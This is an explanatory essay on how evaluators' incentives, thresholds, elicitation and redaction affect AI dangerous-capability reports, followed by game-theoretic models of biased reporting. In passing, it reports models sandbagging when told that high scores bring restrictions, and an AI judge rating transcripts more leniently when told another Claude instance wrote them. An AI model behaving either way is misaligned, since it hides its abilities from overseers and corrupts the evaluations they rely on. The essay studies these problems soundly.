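# How evaluators' incentives affect what AI dangerous-capability reports tell decision-makers

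## Dangerous-capability reports, their authors and what makes them informative

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack, a biological weapon or runaway AI research. Companies that build the most advanced models run these evaluations before release and usually publish the results in a long document called a system card. Outside organisations and government institutes test some of the same models. If a model looks dangerous, the developer may add safeguards or postpone the release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

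The evaluator is whoever tests the model and reports on it. The decision-maker is whoever acts on the report, for instance a company board, a regulator or a legislature. An alarm is a report that the model is dangerously capable, and a reassurance is a report that it is not. Evaluators often care which of the two the report turns out to be. Suppose a regulator would restrict a model once the evidence made danger 30% likely, while the evaluator would want restrictions at 5%. The gap between these thresholds is the evaluator's leaning, in this case towards alarm. An evaluator with an extreme leaning wants the same decision almost whatever the tests show. Such an evaluator's report may still be useful, and a milder leaning does not necessarily spoil a report in proportion to its size, partly because of how evaluators make reports and partly because of what readers can do with them.

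### From a threat to a published report

Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes the usual procedure in four steps. The evaluator works out how a model could cause harm, designs proxy tasks for the harmful ones, tries to get the model to do them, and triggers some action, such as delaying the release, if it succeeds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, published on 9 June, is a useful example because the company explained its reasoning at length and one of its main judgments was close. Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable generally, with safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and gave Mythos, without those safeguards, to a small number of vetted partners.

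Anthropic sets two thresholds for the danger from chemical and biological weapons, and expects to need stronger protections for models that cross them. A model crosses the first, "CB-1", if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known type of weapon. It crosses the second, "CB-2", if it can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel one. An evaluator who wants to avoid an alarming result can do so without altering any data, by leaving a threat out when choosing which ones to set thresholds for.

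Nobody can check these abilities by building a weapon, so every test is a proxy. Anthropic's strongest sign of CB-2 ability came from an exercise in protecting crops. Three plant-disease specialists and three generalist biologists, each with a partner skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. But with only six teams, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five even if all the teams were equally good. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams on the successor model, Mythos 5.1, the specialists came out marginally ahead, although graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. The evaluator chooses the proxy, the comparison group and the number of participants, and when that number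 is small, whoever writes up the result has a lot of room to interpret it.

How informative a report is also depends on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability with tools, prompting, repeated attempts or further training. Release versions refuse many dangerous requests, so testing them would partly measure the refusals. Anthropic therefore ran its expert trials and its automated CB-1 tests on an earlier "helpful-only" copy without the safeguards. It did not compare that copy directly with the final model, but expected similar abilities. The amount of effort can change results greatly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, recount that GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, at first exploited 5% of a class of vulnerabilities on one benchmark of software flaws. With better supporting software, it exploited 71%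 in a single attempt and 100% in several.

They conclude that tests can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but not that it has no more. An evaluator who wants reassurance can therefore stop early and report a genuine low score, while one who wants alarm has to pick easier tasks or read more into each success, because no evaluator can make a model do something beyond its ability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, notes that readers may be unable to tell a weak model from weak elicitation. Rushed testing has the same effect, without anyone intending it. According to NPR, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release, although the evaluators' own voluntary standard describes 20 as often necessary.

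A model may also hide abilities, as some have done in experiments after being told that high scores would bring restrictions (*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites several cases). The resulting error would remain even if every evaluator were disinterested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how much can depend on a model behaving the same way in tests as it does afterwards. If it does, and a misaligned model would misbehave on 1% of tasks, a clean record over 1,000 tests lowers the probability of misalignment from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000.

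Scoring involves judgment. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on the first and 0.77 on the second, on which two earlier models had scored 0.81 and 0.82. Taken at face value, the newer model was less dangerous on the second task. Anthropic found that its answers were shorter and missed small steps that earn points on the rubric, so it did not treat the drop as a real loss of ability. That seems right, and Anthropic passed up a more reassuring reading, but another evaluator could use the same discretion to explain away a score of 0.83. Human ratings leave similar room for judgment. For Mythos 5.1, experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4. Two chemists gave it a 3, which on Anthropic's scale means it was level with a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The median of those ratings is 3, but the mean is 2, which means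 only that the model saves an expert some time.

Someone then has to judge whether all this evidence meets the wording of a threshold. At Anthropic, subject experts write up their findings, collect internal comments and pass the file to a Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides. The company treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged it short of CB-2, but called the second judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. The crop exercise suggested that the model had reached CB-2, as did the views of experts who called it the strongest they had evaluated. The evidence against was that the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers found novel, and that it carried out plans whose flaws it had already detected. Anthropic also gave high scores less weight in general, arguing that AI tends to do worse in real work than in tidy tests. That may be true, but readers cannot check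 how much less weight the scores received.

The result depended heavily on how the threshold was worded. On 26 May, two weeks before the card came out, Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the old version covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. In the June card Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, so it would probably have crossed the old threshold. The new threshold may well be better, and Anthropic put extra biology safeguards on Fable anyway. But "not crossed" in the June card means something different from "not crossed" in an earlier card, so readers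 can't compare the two directly.

Other thresholds leave similar room for judgement. One of the two conditions for OpenAI's "Critical" level in cybersecurity requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" hardened real-world systems, and someone has to decide how many that is. Outside evaluators also have to choose what to emphasise. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that a version of the model without refusals found a way past certain DNA-synthesis screening systems, but adds that a malicious actor would find the method inconvenient in practice. An official reading in a hurry could remember only one of those points.

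Finally, redaction and publication affect what a report tells its readers. Developers have good reasons to withhold details that would help an attacker or expose a trade secret, but readers cannot easily tell those from worse reasons. Anthropic removed one incident entirely from its *Risk Report* (2026), a broader document published in August. The Next Web reported that a Claude model assigned by Anthropic to review the draft rated that incident among the most informative about the models' alignment. Outside reviewers sometimes see more than the public. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, disclosed in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that its version of an earlier Anthropic report contained five passages missing from the published one. A summary can also mislead, even through an honest mistake. For 16 days, until Anthropic corrected it, the executive summary of the Mythos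 5 card gave the risk from misalignment as "low", while the body of the card gave it as "very low".

### Who writes the reports and who acts on them

Four kinds of evaluator produce most of the evidence, and each has something to gain in both directions.

- A developer's own staff gain an earlier launch and more revenue from reassurance, while alarm earns the company a name for caution and advertises how powerful its product is.
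- An outside organisation keeps the developer's goodwill, and with it future access and contracts, by reassuring, while alarm brings public attention and the support of donors who worry about AI.
- A government institute that raises alarms strengthens the case for its own budget and escapes blame for a missed danger, while reassurance suits ministers who want investment.
- A language model acting as judge has no career, but its training may have rewarded leniency or severity, and Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 rated transcripts more favourably when told that another instance of Claude had produced them.

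Developers' reports on their own models are not always reassuring. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra meets the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities, and strengthened its protections accordingly.

The first decision-maker to read a report is usually inside the company, and may be a colleague of the evaluator. Boards and other governing bodies come next. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but had not done so by mid-August 2026, according to The Next Web. Regulators and legislators read mainly what the company publishes. California is now implementing the transparency law for advanced AI that it passed in 2025. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices to matter well beyond the state.

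### Lying, leaning and selection

Most of the worry about incentives concerns bias in sincere judgements, rather than deliberate distortion such as stopping a test early when the evaluator knows the model can do more. The Mythos 5 card contains dozens of defensible judgement calls, and an evaluator who sincerely resolves each doubtful one in the same direction can reach a conclusion far from a neutral person's without writing a false sentence. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) makes this point about fees, shareholdings and later jobs, any of which can weaken scrutiny even without fraud.

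Who becomes an evaluator affects the reports before anyone sees a test result. The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, and most people with the right skills have already had contact with AI companies, as two specialists told NPR. People who find AI frightening may also be more likely to take up this work. Evaluators can therefore report exactly what they believe and still be biased as a group.

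The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Penalties and back-checks (independent repeats of some of the measurements) deter lying but do much less about bias in sincere judgements. Fixing the scoring rules before the results come in, or hiding from graders which model they are grading, would help more with that bias, though neither changes who applies for the job.

### What an alarm is worth

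A report is informative to the extent that it can change a decision-maker's well-founded belief about the danger and improve the resulting decision. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, so the chance of danger before any test is 20%. A careful evaluator catches 90% of the dangerous models and raises alarms on 10% of the harmless ones, which makes 180 correct alarms and 80 false ones. After an alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous is 180 out of 260, or about 69%. The evaluator reassures decision-makers about the other 740 models, 20 of which are dangerous, so the chance of danger after a reassurance is about 2.7%.

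Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and an evaluator who leans towards alarm catches 98% of the dangerous models but also raises alarms on 60% of the harmless ones. That produces 196 correct alarms and 480 false ones, so an alarm raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to only about 29%. The evaluator reassures about the other 324 models, of which 4 are dangerous, so the chance of danger after a reassurance is 1.2%. Leaning towards alarm makes alarms weaker evidence and reassurances stronger evidence, and the opposite leaning does the reverse. If an evaluator catches only 40% of dangerous models and raises alarms on 2% of harmless ones, the chance of danger is 83% after an alarm and still 13% after a reassurance.

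Information theory offers a single measure of the total. The uncertainty in a probability *p* is *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for certainty. At 20% it is 0.72 bits. The information in a report is the average amount by which it reduces that figure:

*I* = *H*(0.20) − [P(alarm) × *H*(danger after alarm) + P(reassurance) × *H*(danger after reassurance)]

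For the careful evaluator this comes to about 0.36 bits, and for the alarm-leaning one to about 0.10.

The alarm-leaning evaluator's report carries less than a third as much information as the careful evaluator's, but it can still be more useful to some regulators. A regulator who restricts models only when danger is more likely than not should act on the careful evaluator's alarms and can ignore the alarm-leaning evaluator, because the chance of danger is only 29% after that evaluator's alarm and 1.2% after its reassurance. A very cautious regulator might allow a release only if the chance of danger is below 2%. The careful evaluator's reassurance leaves the chance at 2.7%, so this regulator would block every model whichever result that evaluator reported. The alarm-leaning evaluator's reassurance leaves it at 1.2%, so the regulator could allow the release of about a third of the models.

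### Bias is not the same as lost information

This arithmetic works even with a biased evaluator, as long as the reader knows the evaluator's habits. If an expert always rates a model's help one point too high, the reader can subtract the point and lose no information. An unbiased evaluator can also be uninformative. If 20% of models are dangerous, someone who raises alarms on a random 20% gets the overall proportion right, but the alarms give no information about which models are dangerous.

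Exaggeration loses information when it gives different cases the same score. On a scale that stops at 4, an expert who adds a point to everything gives a true 3 and a true 4 the same mark, and readers can't recover the difference by subtracting a point. A bare verdict of "not crossed" groups together even more cases, since it covers models far below the threshold as well as models just under it. Publishing the scores behind the verdict restores much of the lost information, because readers can then apply their own thresholds.

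A report is also less informative when the regulator doesn't know which way its evaluator leans. Suppose the careful evaluator and the alarm-leaning one are equally likely to have written it. An alarm then implies about a 40% chance that the model has the dangerous capability, and the report carries 0.18 bits on average, compared with 0.23 if the regulator knew who wrote it. A regulator who mistakes the alarm-leaning evaluator for the careful one does even worse, putting the chance at 69% after an alarm when it should be 29%.

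How informative a report is depends heavily on whether readers can learn the evaluator's error rates, and in this field they mostly cannot. That would take many past reports, each with a clear claim that later turned out right or wrong. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies rarely make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. A regulator may therefore be quite sure that an evaluator is biased but not know how much to correct for it.

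## Theory of reports that cannot be checked

Even a regulator who knows exactly how an evaluator exaggerates can't always correct for it, because the evaluator may respond to the correction. If the regulator subtracts a point from every rating, an evaluator who wants stricter rules can add two points instead of one. The regulator then subtracts two, and the evaluator adds three. On a scale that stops at 4, the evaluator soon gives almost every model a 4.

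Economists use games of cheap talk to study where this process ends. An informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. Sending the message has no direct effect on the sender's payoff, and nobody can check it. Much of a dangerous-capability report is not cheap talk, since evaluators can publish scores and transcripts for others to verify, and their choice of tests limits what they can claim. But readers have to take some of the most important judgements on trust, such as how much weight Anthropic gave to high scores on tidy tests, or how hard an evaluator tried to elicit a model's abilities.

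### Why the reports become vague

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out the standard version of the game. In the simplest case, the danger of an AI model is a number *θ* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. Only the evaluator observes *θ*. The regulator then chooses how strict the restrictions should be, a number *a*. The regulator's loss is (*a* − *θ*)², so the regulator wants the strictness to equal the danger. The evaluator's loss is (*a* − *θ* − *b*)², so the evaluator wants restrictions stricter by *b*. This *b* is the evaluator's leaning, measured in strictness rather than as a gap between thresholds. A positive *b* is a leaning towards alarm, and both sides know *b*.

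Complete honesty is impossible here. If the regulator believed every report, an evaluator with a leaning of 0.1 who observed a danger of 0.5 would report 0.6 and get exactly the restrictions they wanted. A regulator who understands this incentive won't believe every report.

Vague reports can still be credible, though. When two messages lead to different restrictions, the evaluator sends the one whose restriction is closer to *θ* + *b*. It therefore sends the message that leads to the milder restriction when *θ* is below some cut-off, and the other message when *θ* is above it. However the messages are worded, the regulator can learn only which interval the danger lies in, and its best response is to set the strictness at the midpoint of that interval.

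The cut-offs follow from the evaluator's indifference. Call three neighbouring boundaries *x*ₙ₋₁, *x*ₙ and *x*ₙ₊₁. An evaluator who observes exactly *x*ₙ must be indifferent between the restrictions on either side, so that evaluator's ideal, *x*ₙ + *b*, lies halfway between the two midpoints:

*x*ₙ + *b* = ½ [(*x*ₙ₋₁ + *x*ₙ)/2 + (*x*ₙ + *x*ₙ₊₁)/2]

Rearranging gives *x*ₙ₊₁ − *x*ₙ = (*x*ₙ − *x*ₙ₋₁) + 4*b*, which means that each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If the lowest interval has length *w*, then *N* intervals have a total length of *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, and this has to equal 1. Since *w* must be positive, *N* intervals are possible only if

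2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

*Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007) gives the more general reason why the number of intervals is finite. If two possible restrictions were very close together, an evaluator who was supposed to recommend the milder one would always prefer the stricter one. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but they also gave a valid proof of the theorem.

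With a leaning of 0.1, two intervals are possible (2 × 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.4) but three are not (2 × 3 × 2 × 0.1 = 1.2). The boundary is at 0.3, so the evaluator in effect reports either "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the regulator sets the strictness at 0.15 or 0.65. The regulator's average squared error, which is the variance that remains after the report, is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 with no report. An evaluator with no leaning who could use only two messages would put the boundary at 0.5 and leave a variance of 0.021, so the misplaced boundary accounts for about a third of the remaining error.

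In general the remaining variance is 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3. The table gives it for several leanings, assuming as many intervals as possible.

| Leaning *b* | Intervals | Remaining variance | Share of initial variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 96% |
| 0.025 | 4 | 0.008 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 | 0% |

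A small leaning therefore does little harm, but a leaning of a quarter of the scale makes the report worthless. The intervals also get longer towards the top of the scale, so an evaluator who leans towards alarm gives fairly precise reassurances and very vague alarms. This agrees with the earlier error-rate calculation.

The evaluator gains nothing on average from reporting vaguely. A regulator who knows the evaluator's leaning sets an average strictness of 0.5 whatever the evaluator does, and the vagueness harms the evaluator as much as it harms the regulator. Both would be better off if the evaluator could promise, before seeing any results, to report them exactly. But the regulator would have no reason to believe that promise, because the evaluator would benefit from exaggerating the results once it had seen them.

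The figures in the table are also the best that rational players can do. There is always another equilibrium in which the regulator ignores every report and the evaluator, knowing this, has no reason to make them informative. Crawford and Sobel show that, under conditions this example meets, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals before the evaluator learns anything. The game does not guarantee that they will reach it, although people in laboratory versions tend to reveal more than the theory predicts.

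### A yes-or-no decision

Regulators often choose between two options, such as restricting a model and allowing its release. Let *p* be the evaluator's private estimate of the probability that a model is dangerous, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Relative to allowing release, restricting a dangerous model is worth 0.4 to the regulator and restricting a harmless one is worth −0.6. Restricting a model is then worth *p* − 0.6 on average, so the regulator wants to restrict models whose *p* is above 0.6. Without a report, the regulator has only the average *p* of 0.5 to go on, so it allows every release.

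The evaluator wants restrictions whenever *p* is above *t*, and raises an alarm in exactly those cases. After an alarm the average danger is (1 + *t*)/2, which reaches 0.6 only if *t* is at least 0.2. If it is, the regulator follows the alarms, and the evaluator gets the preferred decision about every model and has no reason to report anything else. The value of the report to the regulator is the average gain from the models that the regulator now restricts:

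∫ₜ¹ (*p* − 0.6) d*p* = −0.1 + 0.6*t* − *t*²/2

This equals 0.08 − (0.6 − *t*)²/2, so the loss grows with the square of the leaning. A report is worth 0.08 if the evaluator agrees with the regulator (*t* = 0.6), 0.075 at *t* = 0.5, 0.06 at *t* = 0.4, and 0.035 at *t* = 0.3. At *t* = 0.2 it is worth nothing, because the regulator's gains from restricting dangerous models equal its losses from restricting the others.

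When *t* is below 0.2, the regulator ignores the evaluator's reports. For example, an evaluator with *t* = 0.1 raises alarms about 90% of models, and their average danger is 55%, so the regulator releases them anyway. The evaluator's reassurances about the other 10% may be accurate, but the regulator would have released those models without them.

### Evaluators who want one outcome whatever the facts

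An evaluator with an extreme leaning wants restrictions even when *p* is zero. If any message led to restrictions, this evaluator would send it about every model. The average danger after that message would be 50%, so the regulator would release the model. A finer scale or a longer report wouldn't help, because the evaluator would choose whatever score or wording led to restrictions. More generally, Sobel states that cheap talk conveys something only if senders with different information want different decisions. He notes that this rules out informative cheap talk about quality, since every seller wants buyers to think the product is good.

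The argument depends on there being only one thing to exaggerate. Chakraborty and Harbaugh showed that strongly biased experts can still inform a decision-maker about several things at once by comparing them. Suppose a model's dangers in biology and cybersecurity are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The regulator sets the strictness in each area equal to the expected danger, and the evaluator wants total strictness to be as high as possible. The evaluator says only which danger is greater. The regulator then expects a danger of 2/3 in the area named and 1/3 in the other. Total strictness is 1 whichever area the evaluator names, so the evaluator gains nothing by lying. The report reduces the variance of the regulator's beliefs about each danger by a third, from 1/12 to 1/18.

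An evaluator who cared twice as much about biology as about the other danger would name biology every time, so the regulator would learn nothing from the answer. A comparison that weights the two dangers unequally would make that evaluator indifferent between the two answers again, but the regulator has to know the evaluator's priorities to find the right weights.

A wider choice of decisions can help for a similar reason. Lipnowski and Ravid studied senders who want the same thing whatever the facts, such as a think tank that advises a legislator. The idea behind their result, which *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) summarises, is that every message such a sender uses in equilibrium must bring it the same benefit, because otherwise it would always choose the better one. The sender can therefore secure a given benefit only if there is a set of believable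 messages that each bring at least that benefit.

An evaluator who always wants restrictions can be completely informative about which ones to impose. Suppose a regulator knows that a model has one dangerous ability, which is equally likely to be in biology or cybersecurity. Restricting the right area has a value of 1 and restricting the wrong area has a value of −2, so without a report the regulator does nothing. An evaluator who wants some restriction, and doesn't mind which, can credibly name the area, and the regulator then gets the full value of 1.

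If the evaluator values a restriction on biology at 2 and one on cybersecurity at 1, it is no longer completely honest, but its reports still carry some information. When the danger is in biology, the evaluator always names biology, and when the danger is in cybersecurity, it names biology half the time. A report that names biology is therefore right with probability two-thirds. This leaves the regulator indifferent between restricting biology and doing nothing, and it restricts biology half the time, so either message is worth 1 to the evaluator. The report is worth only 0.25 to the regulator, and all of that value comes from reports that name cybersecurity, the area whose restriction the evaluator values less.

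There is no simple general test for whether a report of this kind is useful. Babichenko and colleagues proved that it is computationally intractable in general to decide whether a receiver can do better than by ignoring the sender. When the receiver has only two options, however, the equilibrium that is best for the sender is easy to compute.

A regulator might therefore learn more from a known alarmist, or from a developer who always recommends release, by asking which of several threats is worst or which safeguard to add first than by asking whether a model is dangerous. This works only to the extent that the evaluator is indifferent between the answers. A developer whose customers mostly write software, for example, would probably prefer restrictions on biology to restrictions on programming.

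### Advice against type

*The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) argued that a decision-maker may do better with a biased adviser than with a neutral one, because a recommendation against the adviser's known bias is especially convincing. For example, if an adviser who nearly always wants restrictions calls a model safe, the evidence must be very reassuring.

This argument doesn't apply in the example where the regulator's threshold is 0.6, because that regulator releases models without any report, so a reassurance changes nothing, however convincing. The argument needs a regulator that restricts models by default. If the threshold is 0.4 instead, restricting a model is worth *p* − 0.4, and without a report the regulator restricts every model because the average danger is 50%. A report is then useful because it lets the regulator release some models, and its value is 0.4*t* − *t*²/2.

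The evaluator with *t* = 0.1, who was no use to the first regulator, is now worth 0.035. This evaluator reassures the regulator about a tenth of models, whose average danger is 5%, and the regulator releases them. Part of the improvement comes from the smaller gap between the two thresholds, which is 0.3 instead of 0.5. But the reassurances are also very strong evidence, and they now change the regulator's decision.

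These reassurances are also rare. An evaluator whose threshold matches the regulator's, at 0.4, gives reassurances for 40% of models. Each is less convincing, since the average danger among those models is 20%, but the report as a whole is worth 0.08, more than twice as much as the more cautious evaluator's. So a single piece of advice that goes against an adviser's usual leaning can be especially informative, even though that adviser is less useful overall than one who agrees with the decision-maker.

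Calvert's claim is more defensible if "neutral" means balanced between the two options rather than sharing the decision-maker's threshold. Suppose a cautious regulator restricts models above 0.2. A balanced evaluator, with a threshold of 0.5, gives reassuring reports on half of all models, and their average danger is 0.25. That is above the regulator's threshold, so the regulator still restricts every model and the report is worthless. The evaluator with *t* = 0.1 provides a report worth 0.015, out of a possible 0.02. By the same reasoning, a regulator strongly inclined to allow releases should consult a relaxed evaluator, whose rare alarms would be convincing enough to act on. In both cases the useful adviser is biased compared with the average person but only slightly biased relative to the regulator.

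All of this assumes that the regulator knows the evaluator's leaning. Suppose the regulator's threshold is 0.4 and the evaluator is equally likely to have a threshold of 0.1 or 0.9. The average danger after a reassurance is 0.41, which is above the regulator's threshold, so the regulator ignores the reassurance. A tenth of these reassurances come from an evaluator with the 0.1 threshold and are excellent evidence, but the regulator can't tell which ones.

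This is a serious problem for dangerous-capability reports because their authors have reasons both to exaggerate danger and to play it down. OpenAI's alarm about GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities seems to go against the company's interest if it mainly wants to sell the model with few restrictions, but not if it mainly wants to advertise the model's power. Readers who can't tell which motive is stronger can't treat the alarm as especially credible just because the developer raised it.

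### Listening to two evaluators

A regulator who hears from two evaluators might hope to play them off against each other. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) analyses this case by adding a second expert to Crawford and Sobel's game. Both experts know *θ* exactly. They report publicly, one after the other, and everyone knows each expert's bias.

If both lean the same way, the regulator gains nothing from the more biased of the two. In Krishna and Morgan's example, one evaluator has a leaning of 1/40 and the other of 1/9. The milder evaluator alone can support four intervals and leaves a variance of 0.0083, while the stronger one alone leaves 0.0332. If neither knew about the other, the regulator could combine their reports and get the variance down slightly, to 0.0081. When they do know about each other, the best equilibrium in which both of them influence the decision leaves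 a variance of 0.0247, about three times as much as the milder evaluator alone. The milder evaluator can exaggerate in the knowledge that the other will go along with it, and this makes precise reports impossible to sustain. The regulator should listen to the milder evaluator and ignore the other. (The result covers equilibria in which greater danger never leads to milder restrictions.)

Evaluators with opposed leanings are far more useful to the regulator. In the equilibrium that Krishna and Morgan construct, the evaluator who leans towards reassurance goes first and proposes a level of strictness. The alarm-leaning evaluator, whose leaning is *b*, then agrees or objects, but the regulator listens to an objection only if it calls for restrictions at least 2*b* stricter than the proposal. If the proposal equals the true danger *θ*, the smallest effective objection would raise strictness to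 *θ* + 2*b*. Both levels are a distance *b* from the alarm-leaning evaluator's ideal of *θ* + *b*, so that evaluator gains nothing by objecting. If the proposal is below *θ*, the alarm-leaning evaluator gains by objecting, and the restrictions end up stricter than *θ*. The evaluator who leans towards reassurance therefore does best by proposing *θ*.

This fails near the top of the scale, where the necessary objection would call for a strictness above 1, which the regulator would never choose. Below 1 − 2*b*, the regulator learns the danger exactly. With *b* = 0.1, this range extends up to 0.8, and the remaining variance is about 0.0007, compared with 0.031 from the alarm-leaning evaluator alone. This holds however strongly the evaluator who goes first leans towards reassurance. The arrangement helps even when the alarm-leaning evaluator would convey nothing alone. With *b* = 1/3, for example,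 the regulator still learns the exact danger of any model below 1/3.

It fails completely when both evaluators are extreme, which in this game means leanings of at least 0.5 in opposite directions. Krishna and Morgan call this the "crossfire effect". If only one evaluator is extreme, that one has to speak first. The published version of the paper, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can bring out the whole truth from evaluators with opposed leanings.

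A developer's own staff and a worried outside evaluator, the obvious pair to apply this to, have opposed leanings but don't fit the other assumptions very well. The worried evaluator can keep the developer's staff from understating the danger only if it can recognise an understatement. An outside evaluator with only a few days' access doesn't know what the developer knows, and may not be able to tell that the developer's proposal is too mild.

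*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Park and Squintani, 2024) studies advisers with imperfect information. Each adviser may know something the other doesn't, which is a reason to consult both, but hearing one can make the other less truthful. A moderately biased adviser tells the truth when a false report would move the decision too far past the adviser's own ideal. A better-informed leader reacts less to any single report, so a false one no longer overshoots and becomes more tempting. The leader may therefore do better by dismissing a loyal adviser to keep a more biased but better-informed one honest. If the better-informed adviser becomes even more biased, the leader should switch back to the loyal one.

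For a regulator, this means that adding an evaluator who shares the regulator's views can have a downside, even if that evaluator is honest and charges nothing. It is hard to say how large the downside would be for AI evaluations. Outside testers often run different tests from the developer's, and the gain from pooling their results could easily be larger than the downside.

### Honest evaluators who worry about looking biased

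The discussion so far has assumed that evaluators care only about the current decision, but most also expect to write more reports and want those to be believed. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) showed that this concern for future credibility can distort the reports of even an unbiased adviser.

In his game the truth is either 0 or 1, and the adviser sees an imperfect signal of it. A "good" adviser wants what the decision-maker wants. A "bad" one always wants the highest possible action, which for AI would mean the strictest restrictions. The decision-maker doesn't know which kind of adviser is speaking, and will consult the same adviser again later.

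A simplified calculation shows that an evaluator can lose credibility by raising a correct alarm and gain it by giving a mistaken reassurance. It assumes that half of all evaluators are unbiased and the other half raise an alarm about every model, that half of all models are dangerous, and that an unbiased evaluator's evidence points the right way 80% of the time. If the unbiased evaluators report honestly, an alarm about a model that later proves dangerous lowers the probability that the evaluator who raised it is unbiased from 50% to 44%, because every biased evaluator would have raised the same alarm. A false alarm lowers the probability to 17%. A reassurance raises it to 100%, even if the model turns out to be dangerous, because only unbiased evaluators give one.

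An unbiased evaluator may therefore reassure the regulator about a model that looks dangerous, so that the regulator will believe its later reports. It can do this entirely for the public good, because it wants its good advice to have an effect in future. Morris found that advisers who care enough about their reputations convey no information at all.

The direction of the distortion depends on which bias the audience suspects. If officials suspect an outside evaluator of exaggerating the risks of AI, the evaluator has a reason to play down a worrying result. If they suspect it of being too close to developers, it has a reason to play the result up. This weakens the case for trusting advice that goes against an evaluator's suspected bias. When an evaluator known for alarmism gives a reassurance, the evidence may be very reassuring, or the evaluator may be trying to repair its reputation before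 a more important decision.

In *Anonymous Accountability*, Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026) ask whether a better rule for disclosing conflicts of interest could improve experts' incentives. They model a panel in which each expert leans towards one of two conclusions, perhaps because of a financial tie, and is privately worse off for reporting the other. The experts differ in ability but don't know how good they are. They submit sealed reports under their own names. After that, an auditor publishes nothing about their leanings, each expert's leaning by name, or just the number of experts who lean each way. Eventually the truth comes out, and the public judges each expert's ability.

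Experts can gain reputation by following evidence that goes against their own leaning. In a large panel where almost no one does this yet, the average gains in the model are in the ratio 1:4:5 under three policies: naming each expert's leaning, keeping leanings secret, and publishing only how many experts lean each way. Naming does worst because it gives experts an excuse. If everyone knows that an expert consults for the industry, people learn little about that expert's ability from a report in the industry's favour, so even a wrong report does little damage to the expert's reputation. Secrecy removes the excuse. Publishing the numbers does slightly better than secrecy because people can see when the reports don't match the leanings on the panel. They can then infer that someone followed the evidence, but they have to work out who it was from the whole set of reports.

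The advantage of publishing only the numbers depends on the size of the panel. With three experts, the incentive is 58% of its level under secrecy, and it exceeds that level only with ten or more. Naming the experts gives 25% of the secrecy level at any panel size. For some combinations of reputational concern and private cost, Lukyanov and Salakhov find that every expert reports in line with their leaning under naming or secrecy. Publishing only the numbers makes it possible for some experts to follow the evidence, though the uninformative outcome also remains possible. For a given pattern of behaviour by the experts, the public learns as much about the truth from the numbers as from the full list of names, so the better incentives don't reduce the information the public gets.

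The result is a useful warning that naming every conflict of interest can backfire, but the rule would be difficult to apply to AI evaluation. The experts in the model want to look competent and are reluctant to contradict their own side, but they don't care what the decision-maker does, so the result doesn't cover an evaluator who is determined to see an AI model restricted or released. It also assumes that the truth eventually comes out. The paper shows that publishing the numbers would still give experts some incentive to follow the evidence if the truth never came out, but not that this incentive would be enough to keep their reports informative. Finally, the public must not already know which way each expert leans, but in a field of a few dozen organisations, most readers could guess from an evaluator's employer and funders.

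## Theory of choosing tests, withholding results and searching for evidence

Cheap talk is the worst case for a reader. Some evidence, such as a transcript in which a model writes a working exploit, is much harder to forge, but an evaluator can withhold it, choose tests that are unlikely to produce it, or not search hard for it. Under some of these conditions, an evaluator's extreme bias harms the reader less than it does in cheap talk.

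### Silence as bad news

Suppose a developer has measured its model's danger, *θ*, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. It can publish the true result or say nothing, and it wants the regulator to think the danger is as low as possible. In cheap talk, where the developer could claim any result, the regulator would learn nothing from a developer with this preference.

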